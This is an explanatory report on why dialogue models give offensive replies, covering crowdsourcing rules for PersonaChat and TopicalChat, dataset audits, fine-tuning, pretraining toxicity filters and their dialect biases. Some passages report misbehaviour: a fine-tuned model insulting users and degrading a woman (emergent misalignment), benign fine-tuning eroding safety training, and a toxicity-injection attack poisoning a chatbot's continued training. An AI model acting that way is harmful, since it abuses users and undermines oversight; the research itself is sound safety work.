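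BlenderBot's rate of offensive replies depends heavily on how many people would have to object for a reply to count. Raters judged 45% of its replies in the adversarial test unacceptable to somebody, but thought most people would object to only 12%. DialoGPT's overall score was about the same, but raters thought most people would object to 23% of its replies. For the system with the improved classifier, that figure was 0.6%, or one reply.

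## Conversations collected under a ban on profanity

Fine-tuning BlenderBot on polite data made it less offensive in ordinary conversation but gave no measurable protection against people who tried to provoke it. The DEAM argument relies on similar data and on the claim that the collectors of TopicalChat and PersonaChat asked their workers to avoid profanity. The papers that introduced the two datasets describe the workers' task in some detail, but neither mentions such a request.

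### Instructions and checks

For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) collected PersonaChat through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group of workers wrote 1,155 character descriptions, each with at least five short sentences and no real personal information. Other workers then played these characters in pairs, with instructions to "chat with the other person naturally and try to get to know each other". When early workers talked too much about themselves, the researchers told workers to both ask and answer questions. They also limited messages to 15 words, paid a bonus for good conversations and told workers not to copy the character descriptions.

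Zhang and colleagues describe an automatic check only for copying. The software returned an error if a message repeated the character description. They added this check because people may repeat such text unwittingly even when asked not to. People can also offend unwittingly, so a request to avoid inappropriate remarks would need a check at least as much, but the paper reports none.

The DEAM description of PersonaChat as collected under a ban on profanity is probably right, although the paper that introduced the dataset doesn't confirm it. Researchers often leave routine rules of conduct out of a paper, and the full wording is part of the original crowdsourcing task, which ParlAI, Facebook's software platform for dialogue research, archives. Xu and colleagues give some indirect support for a ban when they say that the workers who wrote BlenderBot's fine-tuning data were told not to offend.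 That data includes ConvAI2, which *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge ConvAI2* describes as PersonaChat with some formatting changes and a new test set. Two of PersonaChat's creators, Emily Dinan and Jason Weston, were among Xu's co-authors and presumably knew what instructions the workers had read.

There is less evidence of a ban on profanity for TopicalChat. Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, who introduced it in *Topical-Chat* (2019), gave each pair of workers some combination of a Washington Post article, short Wikipedia extracts and fun facts from Reddit, and asked for a coherent and engaging conversation based on them. They discarded articles with profane language before choosing the final 3,088, but neither the 2019 paper nor their extended version from 2023 mentions telling workers not to swear. Ghazarian and colleagues may have had the article filter in mind,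 or they may have known of an instruction that the papers omit.

Filtering the articles directly affects what workers read, but only indirectly affects what they write. Politics was one of the dataset's eight topics, and an article can report a politician's insults without any swear words. The papers don't mention a similar filter for the fun facts.

TopicalChat's collectors accepted only workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, and asked each worker to rate every message from their partner on a five-point scale. They then used manual review and automated checks to ensure that the conversations were "acceptable". Reviewers may well have rejected abusive conversations, but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues don't define "acceptable" or say how many conversations they rejected, so it is unclear from the papers how strictly they screened for offensive content.

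The workers also labelled the sentiment of their own messages, and two of the eight labels were "angry" and "disgusted". An auditor could start with the messages given those two labels. The labels would be a rough guide, since a person can be angry about a film without offending anyone, and the writer of a polite insult may well label it neutral.

The ethics statement also covers only part of the DEAM experiments. To compare DEAM with earlier methods, Ghazarian and colleagues also applied its edits to technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, everyday dialogues from the DailyDialog collection, and a set of empathetic conversations. Nothing in the statement indicates that these datasets were free of profanity.

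### What an instruction might change

Even if both groups of workers were told to avoid profanity, clean conversations alone would not show how much the instruction helped. The workers were strangers to each other, they were working for money, and they mostly talked about subjects such as pets, films and jobs. TopicalChat's workers also had a nearly perfect record to protect. Many people in that position would be polite without being asked.

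A trial could test whether the instruction to avoid profanity reduces offensive messages by giving it to a random half of the workers, keeping the task and pay the same, and having readers judge the messages without knowing who received it. No known trial has done this, although it would need little data. If 0.5% of messages were offensive without the instruction and 0.25% with it, about 9,400 messages from each group, or about 12% of the size of PersonaChat in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need somewhat more messages than this because a few workers may write most of the offensive ones.

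The closest available evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, whose workers wrote fewer unsafe messages after new instructions steered them away from swearing. This was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised one, and the workers' job was to provoke a chatbot. But it suggests that workers respond to instructions and that a good deal of offensive text can remain even so.

The wording of a ban also matters. In the 2019 Facebook study, a ban on listed obscenities would have prevented fewer than a fifth of the offensive messages even from workers who could swear freely, and some of those workers would presumably have expressed the same insult in other words.

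### Audits of dialogue datasets

Neither dataset paper reports how many of its messages are offensive. Henderson and colleagues audited four other dialogue datasets in 2017, before PersonaChat and TopicalChat appeared, using a classifier that separates hate speech from other offensive language. They then trained two dialogue models of different designs on the Twitter conversations and applied the same classifier to the models' replies. The table gives the share of messages in each category:

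| Source of the messages | Hate speech | Other offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit discussions of politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Twitter conversations | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Ubuntu technical support | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Two models trained on Twitter, random sampling | 0.65% and 0.47% | 4.06% and 3.60% |
| The same two models, beam search | 0.01% and 0.06% | 0.21% and 0.48% |

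The audit covered no conversations written by paid crowd workers, so it did not directly test a ban on profanity. Offensive language was about 28 times as common in the Twitter conversations as in the Ubuntu ones, perhaps because Ubuntu users were asking for help with their computers, or because the support channels had their own rules. A dataset can therefore contain very little offensive language without an instruction to paid writers. It can still contain some, since at the Ubuntu rate PersonaChat's 162,064 messages would include about 210 offensive ones.

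The classifier flagged some harmless messages as offensive, an error that matters most in datasets with few offensive messages. It labelled "killing a process", which means stopping a program, as hate speech, and the researchers had to correct the Ubuntu figures. If 0.1% of the messages in a dataset are offensive, and a classifier finds all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, about ten of every eleven flagged messages will be harmless. Anyone auditing PersonaChat or TopicalChat would therefore need to read the flagged messages, as well as a sample of the others to find what the classifier had missed.

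The two models' results are good evidence that training data affects ordinary replies. The researchers tested the models on ordinary Twitter conversations kept out of training. With random sampling, which chooses words in proportion to their probabilities, the models produced offensive language at close to Twitter's rate of 3.63%. With beam search, which looks for the most likely complete reply, the rate was between 8 and 17 times lower than Twitter's. A similar model trained only on PersonaChat would probably have given offensive replies very rarely in conversations like those in PersonaChat. Ghazarian and colleagues' reasoning is strongest for such a model, which learns everything from one dataset, but later chatbots learn from more than one.

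### Why clean fine-tuning leaves pretraining in place

BlenderBot's 1.5 billion pretraining examples from Reddit outnumber the messages in PersonaChat by about 9,000 to one. But the order of training matters as well as the amount of data. Fine-tuning starts from the parameters that pretraining produced and adjusts them to make the new replies more likely. If $x_i$ is a conversation so far, $y_i$ is the worker's next message and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the training program tries to minimise

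$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Each term in this sum corresponds to a conversation in the fine-tuning set. If the workers were polite to each other, almost none of the $x_i$ contain an insult, so almost no term depends on how the model answers one. Fine-tuning makes polite replies to a question about someone's dog more likely, and abusive ones less likely, because the probabilities add up to 1. It changes the model's replies to an insult only indirectly, through the parameters the model uses for every input.

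Training can have substantial side effects, as BlenderBot's improvement on Reddit conversations showed. But the training objective has no term for removing what the model learned from abusive threads. Developers also try to change the parameters no more than necessary, because they want the model to keep most of what it learned in pretraining, including grammar and general knowledge.

The choice of fine-tuning data adds to the problem. *Can You Put it All Together* (2020), which introduced a dataset that BlenderBot's developers used for fine-tuning, argues that indiscriminate pretraining on online conversations is unlikely by itself to teach a chatbot to avoid toxic replies. Researchers responded by collecting data for particular skills. That dataset blends three skills, none of which is responding to abuse: talking about oneself and getting to know a partner, discussing a topic knowledgeably,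 and showing empathy.

### Agreement learned from Reddit

Fine-tuning on clean conversations may not stop a chatbot from agreeing with offensive remarks. *Just Say No* found this habit in both Reddit users and models trained on their conversations. Five workers labelled each of the study's 2,000 threads, and a message counted as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of them said so. The labels justify treating agreement as a form of offence, because 91% of the human replies that agreed with an offensive comment were also offensive.

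The researchers then applied classifiers to 5 million Reddit threads and found that users were about three times as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. They suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment often don't answer it. The replies in the training data therefore come disproportionately from people who agreed, and a profanity filter would not correct this.

To see whether cleaner data would help, the researchers made training sets of about 250,000 threads each, choosing replies that their classifiers confidently labelled as safe, neutral or both. They fine-tuned some copies of DialoGPT only on the chosen replies. For other copies they used control tokens, as Xu and colleagues had, set to "safe", "neutral" or both. Earlier figures for the copies fine-tuned on chosen replies came from the classifiers, which were unreliable. On DialoGPT's own replies, the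 best offence classifier had an F1 score of only 0.49 out of 1. The human ratings are better evidence, although they cover only 250 threads, all ending in an offensive comment:

| System | Offensive replies | Agreeing replies | Plausible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 65.2% |
| DialoGPT fine-tuned on safe, neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% | 77.2% |
| DialoGPT with "safe" and "neutral" tokens | 22.8% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
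| BlenderBot | 13.6% | 26.0% | 91.2% |

The researchers emphasise that fine-tuning on replies selected as safe and neutral reduced offensive replies by 29%, from 65 to 46, and agreement by 19%, from 53 to 43. Nearly one in five replies were still offensive. The fall in offensive replies is barely large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the fall in agreement could easily be due to chance.

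BlenderBot may have agreed more often than DialoGPT because more of its replies made sense, rather than because polite fine-tuning made it too agreeable. About a third of DialoGPT's replies made no sense in context (last column), and such replies can hardly agree with anything. If all the agreeing replies were plausible ones, DialoGPT agreed in about 33% of its plausible replies and BlenderBot in 29%. A rate of 29% would still be high for a chatbot whose last training data came from polite strangers.

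BlenderBot also swore in the automatic test. On 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment, 39 of its replies (7.8%) contained an entry from a list of 378 bad words and phrases, compared with 28 (5.6%) for DialoGPT. The difference may be due to chance, and some of the listed words may have been harmless in context. Still, one would expect fewer than 39 such replies if clean fine-tuning data had removed profanity from the model's vocabulary.

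### Adding profanity to harmless answers

The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025) reports the reverse experiment, in which the fine-tuning data contained a lot of profanity but was supposed to contain nothing hostile. The author wanted to know whether a change of style alone could cause emergent misalignment, an effect in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security flaws, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

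The author had a model answer requests for information on randomly chosen Wikipedia topics. Another model was instructed to rewrite the answers with frequent swearing but keep the facts and helpful content. Two models then reviewed each rewrite and rejected it if it added anything else objectionable, such as hostility towards the reader or a derogatory description of a people or place. About 2,000 rewrites passed both reviews. The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these and another, the control, on the original answers. The author then gave both copies prompts from earlier research on emergent misalignment, including a request for help with boredom and an offer to grant the model a wish.

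A separate model scored the replies from 0 to 100 on how well they matched human values. It gave a crude but harmless description of a seed bank a 10, so the author switched to a different grader and told it to disregard tone. This reduced the bias against swearing but did not remove it. The author then read the 75 lowest-scoring replies and judged 10 clearly malicious, 2 selfish without malice, and the other 63 (84%) neither. Relying on the grader would therefore have greatly exaggerated the harm. The control model gave no malicious replies.

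A reply can also be offensive without being malicious, so the number of offensive replies may be higher than 10. In one published example, a user says only that they are bored, and the model insults them while offering to help. In another, the model uses its wish to ask for help tracking down a woman, whom it describes in degrading sexual terms. Both replies are offensive whatever their intent.

The reviewers were supposed to remove hostility towards the reader from the training data, so the insults probably came from associations the model already had. People who swear a lot in web text are presumably also more likely to insult others, and a model that learns to write like them may pick up both habits. The author interprets the results this way and considers them consistent with OpenAI's hypothesis that emergent misalignment happens when a model adopts a persona. Most of the replies sounded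 to the author like a person who swears a lot, and even the harmful ones resembled ordinary human nastiness more than the cartoonish villainy seen in similar experiments.

If this is right, banning profanity from fine-tuning data helps somewhat even against offensive replies that contain no swear words, because it avoids pushing the model towards an abusive persona, though it doesn't remove that persona. The author reports that commercial models also showed misaligned behaviour without any fine-tuning when a prompt told them to swear, but the post gives no rates.

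The experiment is small and has several weaknesses. It has a single author and covers one model with 8 billion parameters. The post doesn't include the number of replies the 75 came from, so the 10 malicious ones can't be turned into a rate. The swearing made it obvious which model had written each reply, so the judging could not be blind. Members of the author's family reviewed 10 of the ratings, which was the only check on the judging. The control model was trained on the full set of original answers, including those whose rewrites had failed review, though the author doubts this made a practical difference.

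Hostile examples may also have remained in the training data. The author checked only 30 of the accepted rewrites by hand. Even if none of the 30 contained hostility, as many as 10% of the full set, or about 200 examples, could have. That could matter, because about 40 toxic examples were enough to do harm in Abbas and colleagues' dialect experiment. Another useful control would be a model trained on the same answers in a different informal style, such as slang without swear words. If that model became just as hostile, the cause would be informality rather than profanity.

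### Ordinary fine-tuning and continued training

Larger studies have found that fine-tuning on clean, factual answers isn't always harmless, although the control model in the profanity experiment suggests that it is. *The Effect of Fine-Tuning on Language Model Toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) examined Gemma, Llama and Phi models whose developers had already reduced their toxicity. A small amount of further fine-tuning on data with no hostile purpose could significantly change how often the models produced toxic text. In versions fine-tuned by members of the public, the changes were hard to predict.

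In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers. Both models then complied with more harmful requests. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples had a larger effect. The result is relevant to offensive replies mainly when users ask for abusive text.

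Both findings make sense if safety training is a late and fairly shallow adjustment. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken that training while leaving the earlier pretraining largely intact. Xu and colleagues saw something similar in 2020, when training on polite conversations made a chatbot lose its learned tendency to change the subject after abuse. Someone who publishes a dialogue dataset therefore can't guarantee, just by excluding profanity, that fine-tuning on it won't make a chatbot more offensive. Checking this requires testing the chatbot before and after fine-tuning, with both hostile and polite messages.

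Telling writers to avoid profanity also stops working when a developer keeps training a chatbot on conversations with its users, because nobody can make the users follow the instructions. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) studied this case. An adversary ran software agents that posed as users and sent toxic messages written by language models, and these messages entered the next round of training. The adversary could raise the chatbot's general toxicity or choose which kinds of query would trigger a toxic reply. Several existing defences against toxicity became much weaker when the adversary adapted to them.

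An adversary can attack a chatbot that trains on its users' messages without access to the original dataset, so collecting that dataset from polite crowd workers offers little protection. The attack works only if the developer doesn't remove toxic messages before training and the adversary sends a large enough share of the messages. The developer can limit the damage by screening new conversations, capping how many each account contributes, or testing each new version before release.

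## Removing toxic text from pretraining data

Developers who want cleaner pretraining data have to remove pages from web text that already exists. There are far too many pages for people to read, so developers have to use a program to choose which ones to remove. The choice of program matters because a blocklist, a classifier and a likelihood-based filter can give opposite results for the same sentence.

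### How the filters decide

The makers of C4 filtered it with a public blocklist of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". A single match deletes the whole page, so longer pages are more likely to be removed. According to figures in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest.

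A developer using a classifier deletes every page whose toxicity score is above a chosen cut-off, so a lower cut-off removes more pages. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that Perspective's documentation recommends cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.9, but researchers have used cut-offs as low as 0.05.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, use a language model to judge what kind of statement would fit on a page. Their method has four steps:

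1. Train a language model, in their case with 1.5 billion parameters, on the unfiltered text.
2. Write short statements of the views to remove, such as a claim that one race is inferior to another.
3. Add each statement to the opening of each page and compute how probable the model finds it there.
4. Delete the page if any of the statements is too probable.

In symbols, the filter deletes page $d$ if

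$$\max_t \log P(t \mid d) > -4$$

where $t$ ranges over the statements. If the logarithm is an average per token, as its size suggests, the cut-off corresponds to a probability of about 1.8% for each token. A racist claim is a likelier continuation of a racist page than of a recipe, so the method can detect a hateful page that contains no listed word.

Take a friendly sentence, "Damn, that soup is good", and a hateful one, "People of that faith are always courteous, but they should not be allowed to raise children". The outcomes below are what one would expect from how the filters work, not measurements:

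| Filter | Friendly, profane sentence | Polite, hateful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist that includes "damn" | Removed | Kept |
| Classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 | Probably removed | Probably kept |
| Likelihood filter with a statement against the same faith | Probably kept | Probably removed |

The classifier would probably get the first sentence wrong because Perspective tends to score harmless swearing as toxic. The likelihood filter gets both right only if someone has written a statement about that faith or a similar one. In practice, Ngo and colleagues ran a blocklist first, which would delete the soup sentence anyway. Real pages also contain many sentences, so a blocklist would remove a long article for a single "damn" that might hardly change its toxicity score.

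To check the likelihood filter, Ngo and colleagues had eleven co-workers label a sample of pages. The co-workers judged 9.4% of the pages marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of those marked to be kept. If the pages marked for removal were the top-scoring 10%, as the paper implies, they included about 61% of all the harmful pages. But 83% of the pages marked for removal were harmless, and another 6% explained or opposed hateful views. The final version of the filter removed a page of house rules on which a newspaper asked readers to keep their comments civil.

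### Toxic text from harmless openings

Researchers often test whether removing toxic text changes what a model writes by using sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score sentences from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data that consists of pages linked from Reddit. They took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale and cut each in half, using the first half as the opening. About 22,000 openings scored 0.5 or higher and count as toxic, and about 77,000 count as non-toxic.

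Because of this procedure, the non-toxic openings are less ordinary than they sound. Half of the original sentences were toxic, but fewer than a quarter of the openings were, so at least 35% of the non-toxic openings must come from sentences that scored as toxic overall, whose human writers went on to write something toxic after the opening.

Gehman and colleagues had five language models write 25 continuations of each opening, each up to 20 tokens long. Depending on the model, 44% to 60% of the non-toxic openings and 82% to 90% of the toxic ones led to at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-2, 48% of the non-toxic openings did, which implies a toxicity rate of about 2.6% per continuation if every opening carries the same risk, and somewhat more if the risk is concentrated in a few openings. None of the models had the later training that chatbots receive.

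The 44% comes from CTRL, which the paper describes as trained on several kinds of text, each marked with a label. The researchers set the label to "Wiki", and the paper treats the result as a sign that even a model trained only on Wikipedia can produce toxic text. But CTRL also learned from other text, so the result is not evidence about clean pretraining data. It shows that a label for clean text gives little protection, which fits Xu and colleagues' experience with control tokens.

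Gehman and colleagues also examined training data with Perspective, which rated as toxic 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText and 4.3% of those in GPT-2's actual training set, even though OpenAI had excluded pages linked from a list of offensive Reddit forums. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had been linked from a forum that Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 from a white nationalist forum that it banned. News sites rated poorly for factual reliability had a larger share of toxic articles. A developer can use a page's origin to decide whether to remove it, without judging its wording.

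The researchers then trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 non-toxic documents. The share of non-toxic openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%, and the share of toxic openings fell from 88% to 59%. The same training on toxic documents raised the share for non-toxic openings to 77%, so the effect depended on the documents' content. Preventing the model from writing any word on C4's blocklist reduced the shares only to 43% and 81%. Blocking profanity in the output therefore left most of the toxicity in place, even as measured by a classifier that is oversensitive to swearing.

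### Models pretrained on filtered text

To find out what a model would write if it had never seen the removed text, researchers have to pretrain separate models from scratch. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, did this with models of 1.4 billion parameters, and Longpre and colleagues did it with models of 1.5 billion. Both used Perspective to filter C4 and to grade the results. Welbl and colleagues started from the version that had already passed the blocklist, and Longpre and colleagues from one that had not. The last two columns give the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25:

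| Study and filter | Text kept | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl: blocklist only | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Welbl: blocklist, cut-off 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Welbl: blocklist, cut-off 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Welbl: blocklist, cut-off 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| Longpre: no filter | 100% | 42% | 85% |
| Longpre: cut-off 0.7 | 86% | 35% | 71% |
| Longpre: cut-off 0.5 | 76% | 30% | 65% |
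| Longpre: cut-off 0.3 | 61% | 20% | 55% |
| Longpre: blocklist only | 79% | 32% | 75% |

Filtering worked in both studies, and stricter filters worked better. The cut-offs are not comparable between the studies. A cut-off of 0.2 removed less text from Welbl and colleagues' data than 0.3 did in the other study, partly because the blocklist had already deleted many high-scoring pages.

Even the strictest filters left a good deal of toxicity. Assuming all openings of a kind carry the same risk, Welbl and colleagues' cut-off of 0.05 reduced the rate per continuation from about 2.3% to 0.7% after non-toxic openings and from 7.8% to 2.1% after toxic ones. The proportional reduction was about the same for both. But these openings are short and fixed, so the result is little evidence of how the filtered model would respond to an adversary who searches for inputs tailored to it.

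The blocklist did surprisingly well in Longpre and colleagues' experiment, at least with non-toxic openings. It kept slightly more text than the 0.5 cut-off, and its result was within two points. But Perspective reacts strongly to swear words and nobody rated these texts by hand, so some of this may reflect less profanity rather than less offence.

Human raters confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity in samples from Welbl and colleagues' models. They also found that most of the highest-scoring texts from the heavily filtered models were false alarms. Of the texts that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest filter, 30% contained the word "gay". The table may therefore understate how much strict filtering reduces toxicity, although Perspective also misses polite contempt.

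Ngo and colleagues' filter removed far less text, 3.7%. They trained models of 355 million parameters and compared their maximum toxicity, which reflects the worst texts among 5,000 samples rather than how often a model is toxic. It was 0.93 for the model trained on unfiltered text, 0.88 with a blocklist, and 0.78 with the blocklist and the likelihood filter. Training the blocklist model further on the filtered text lowered its score to 0.80, almost as low as pretraining on that text from the start. Together with the improvement in GPT-2, this suggests that later training on clean text can achieve much of what filtering does on such tests, but it doesn't show that the effects of the two are equally hard to undo.

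In Welbl and colleagues' tests, checking the output was more effective than any of the data filters. They had the model generate up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to choose an acceptable one. With no extra filtering of the training data, this cut the figures to 5% for non-toxic openings and 31% for toxic ones. Adding the strictest data filter lowered them to 1% and 8%. A developer who controls the finished system can use both methods, but anyone who runs a downloaded model without the output check benefits only from the data filter.

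### What the model loses

Longpre and colleagues also fine-tuned their models to detect toxic text and to answer questions. The changes below are relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4:

| Filter | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 0.9 | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Cut-off 0.7 | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Cut-off 0.5 | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Cut-off 0.3 | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Remove the least toxic 8% instead | +1.4% | +1.7% |

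At the strictest cut-off, detection worsened mainly on one dataset, DynaHate, in which people wrote hateful messages to fool a classifier. The score on its hardest test fell from 84.2 to 75.6 out of 100, while scores on the two other datasets fell by less than two points. A model that saw little abuse in pretraining thus seems to have most trouble with disguised abuse, even after training on labelled examples. This matters more for a chatbot that must recognise an insult itself to respond well than for a system that uses a separate classifier.

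Losses as small as 1% could easily be noise, because the paper reports two sets of detection scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by almost two points on one test.

Longpre and colleagues point out that the loss in question answering may come from having less text to learn from. Their experiments with quality filters, which keep pages that resemble books and Wikipedia, suggest that this is not the full explanation. One such filter removed more than half of C4 and still improved question answering by 0.7%. The kind of text removed evidently matters as well as the amount. The average toxic document in C4 was 2.5 times as long as the average document overall, and the quality classifier also rated toxic documents higher than non-toxic ones, so a toxicity filter may remove a good deal of useful prose.

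The quality filters also raised toxic generation, by 7% to 11%. This is probably because books, which score well for quality, contain more profanity and sexual content than most web text.

Welbl and colleagues measured how well their models predict text. Their strictest filter discarded 78% of the documents, more than most developers would accept. With that filter, the average probability the model gave to each token fell by about 16% on the least toxic documents and 59% on the most toxic. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50% to 35%.

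The likelihood filter appeared to reduce accuracy much less than the blocklist did. Ngo and colleagues' models scored 68.0% on LAMBADA with no filter, 62.2% with the blocklist and 67.5% with both filters. The last figure is odd because the likelihood filter only removed a few per cent more pages from text that had already passed the blocklist, which would not normally raise accuracy by five points. Ngo and colleagues infer that the remaining text was better, but a difference between the training runs could also explain the rise, and repeated runs would be needed to find out.

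### The harmless pages that filters remove

Dodge and colleagues studied the pages that C4's blocklist had deleted. They sorted a random sample of 100,000 into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The blocklist includes the word "sex", so a page of health advice can be deleted for using it.

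Pages that mention sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mention race or ethnicity. When the researchers read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or relationships.

The blocklist also removed very different shares of text by dialect:

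| Most likely variety of English | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07% of the pages in C4 were in African American English. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in that dialect, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues identified the dialects with a model trained on tweets, which may be unreliable on web pages. If the model mislabels some profane pages as African American English, it would exaggerate the gap. But the gap is large, and the researchers advise against using blocklists on web data at all.

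Replacing the blocklist with a classifier doesn't solve this, because classifiers have similar biases. Filtering made Welbl and colleagues' models worse at predicting tweets in both African American and white-aligned English, but the decline was larger for African American English. It was also larger for text about women than about men, and for text about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports a similar result for dialect with other methods of reducing toxicity.

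Developers can reduce these errors by having a classifier review what a blocklist flags. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous knowledge rather than toxicity, did this for the last stage of pretraining. The blocklist flagged 9.4% of the documents at that stage, and the classifier cleared almost half of them, so only 5.0% were removed. The same method could keep health pages that a list of sexual terms would remove, if the classifier is less biased than the list.

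### What developers do, and what newer experiments add

Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known models released between 2018 and early 2023. All of them used some kind of quality filter, but only four (T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM) are listed with a toxicity filter. Quality filters can increase toxic generation, so the usual practice of filtering for quality but not toxicity may have made raw models of that period slightly more offensive.

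Some developers filter by web address before they examine any text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes blocking 4.6 million domains and scoring other addresses by the words they contain, with more weight for more severe words. This takes little computation, but one decision can remove a whole site. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a similar list includes many harmless sites, because the developers preferred deleting too much to deleting too little.

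*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight strategies for removing harmful text, so there was no single standard by early 2025. The survey predates the models that most people use in late 2026. A statement that a developer "filtered for toxicity" means little without the tool, the cut-off and the share of text removed.

Recent experiments give conflicting hints about whether filtering becomes more worthwhile as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared unfiltered web text with several filtered versions. Given enough training, a model with 1 billion parameters made the best predictions when trained on the unfiltered text, so discarding text may do more harm as developers train for longer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found instead that filtering became more effective with scale.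 Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. With the filter, their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the unwanted subject.

Token filtering could in principle remove one abusive sentence and keep the rest of a useful page. It is unclear whether it would work as well on offensive language as on medical knowledge, because an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words, without the specialised terms and facts that a model can't easily reconstruct.

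None of these scale experiments measured toxic generation, so they don't test Longpre and colleagues' trade-off. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) does measure toxicity, and compares its own method with a word filter and a classifier filter. But it uses the same classifier, Detoxify, to remove toxic training examples and to grade the models, which the paper describes as the best case for the defender. To test the trade-off on a current chatbot, researchers would need to pretrain matched models with and without the filter, give both the same later training, and have people judge the replies.

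## How models trained on filtered data respond to hostile input

Since 2025, several groups have run parts of this experiment on small models. They compare models pretrained on different amounts of toxic text and then given the same later training, though they use automatic graders instead of people. Their results are relevant to Xu and colleagues' worry that a model trained without any abusive text may copy abuse or agree with it.

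### Adding 4chan posts to clean web text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that leaving toxic text in the pretraining data can make the finished model less toxic. They pretrained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. For other copies, they added posts from 4chan's politics board in steps of 5% up to 25%, keeping the amount of C4 the same. They trained two models on each mixture.

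They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity. The main one was steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it writes, in this case to weaken toxicity. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of later training in which the model learns to favour the better of two replies. The test prompts were 3,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups. Perspective scored the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100:

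| Pretraining data | Later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
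| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

Without any intervention, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With strong steering, it was less toxic, scoring 2.6 on ToxiGen compared with 19.8 for the clean model. But strong steering also did much more damage to the 4chan model. The average probability it gave to each token of ordinary text fell by about 46%, compared with 24% for the clean model, so its low toxicity score may partly reflect text that no longer made much sense.

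Comparing the models at similar losses is fairer. Under weak steering, their losses were almost equal, and the 4chan model's ToxiGen score was less than half the clean model's. Its advantage on RealToxicityPrompts was smaller, at 20.1 against 24.8. The 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering also had similar losses. In that comparison, the 4chan model's toxicity was still much lower on ToxiGen but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts. The benefit is therefore large for statements about demographic groups but much less certain for general sentence openings.

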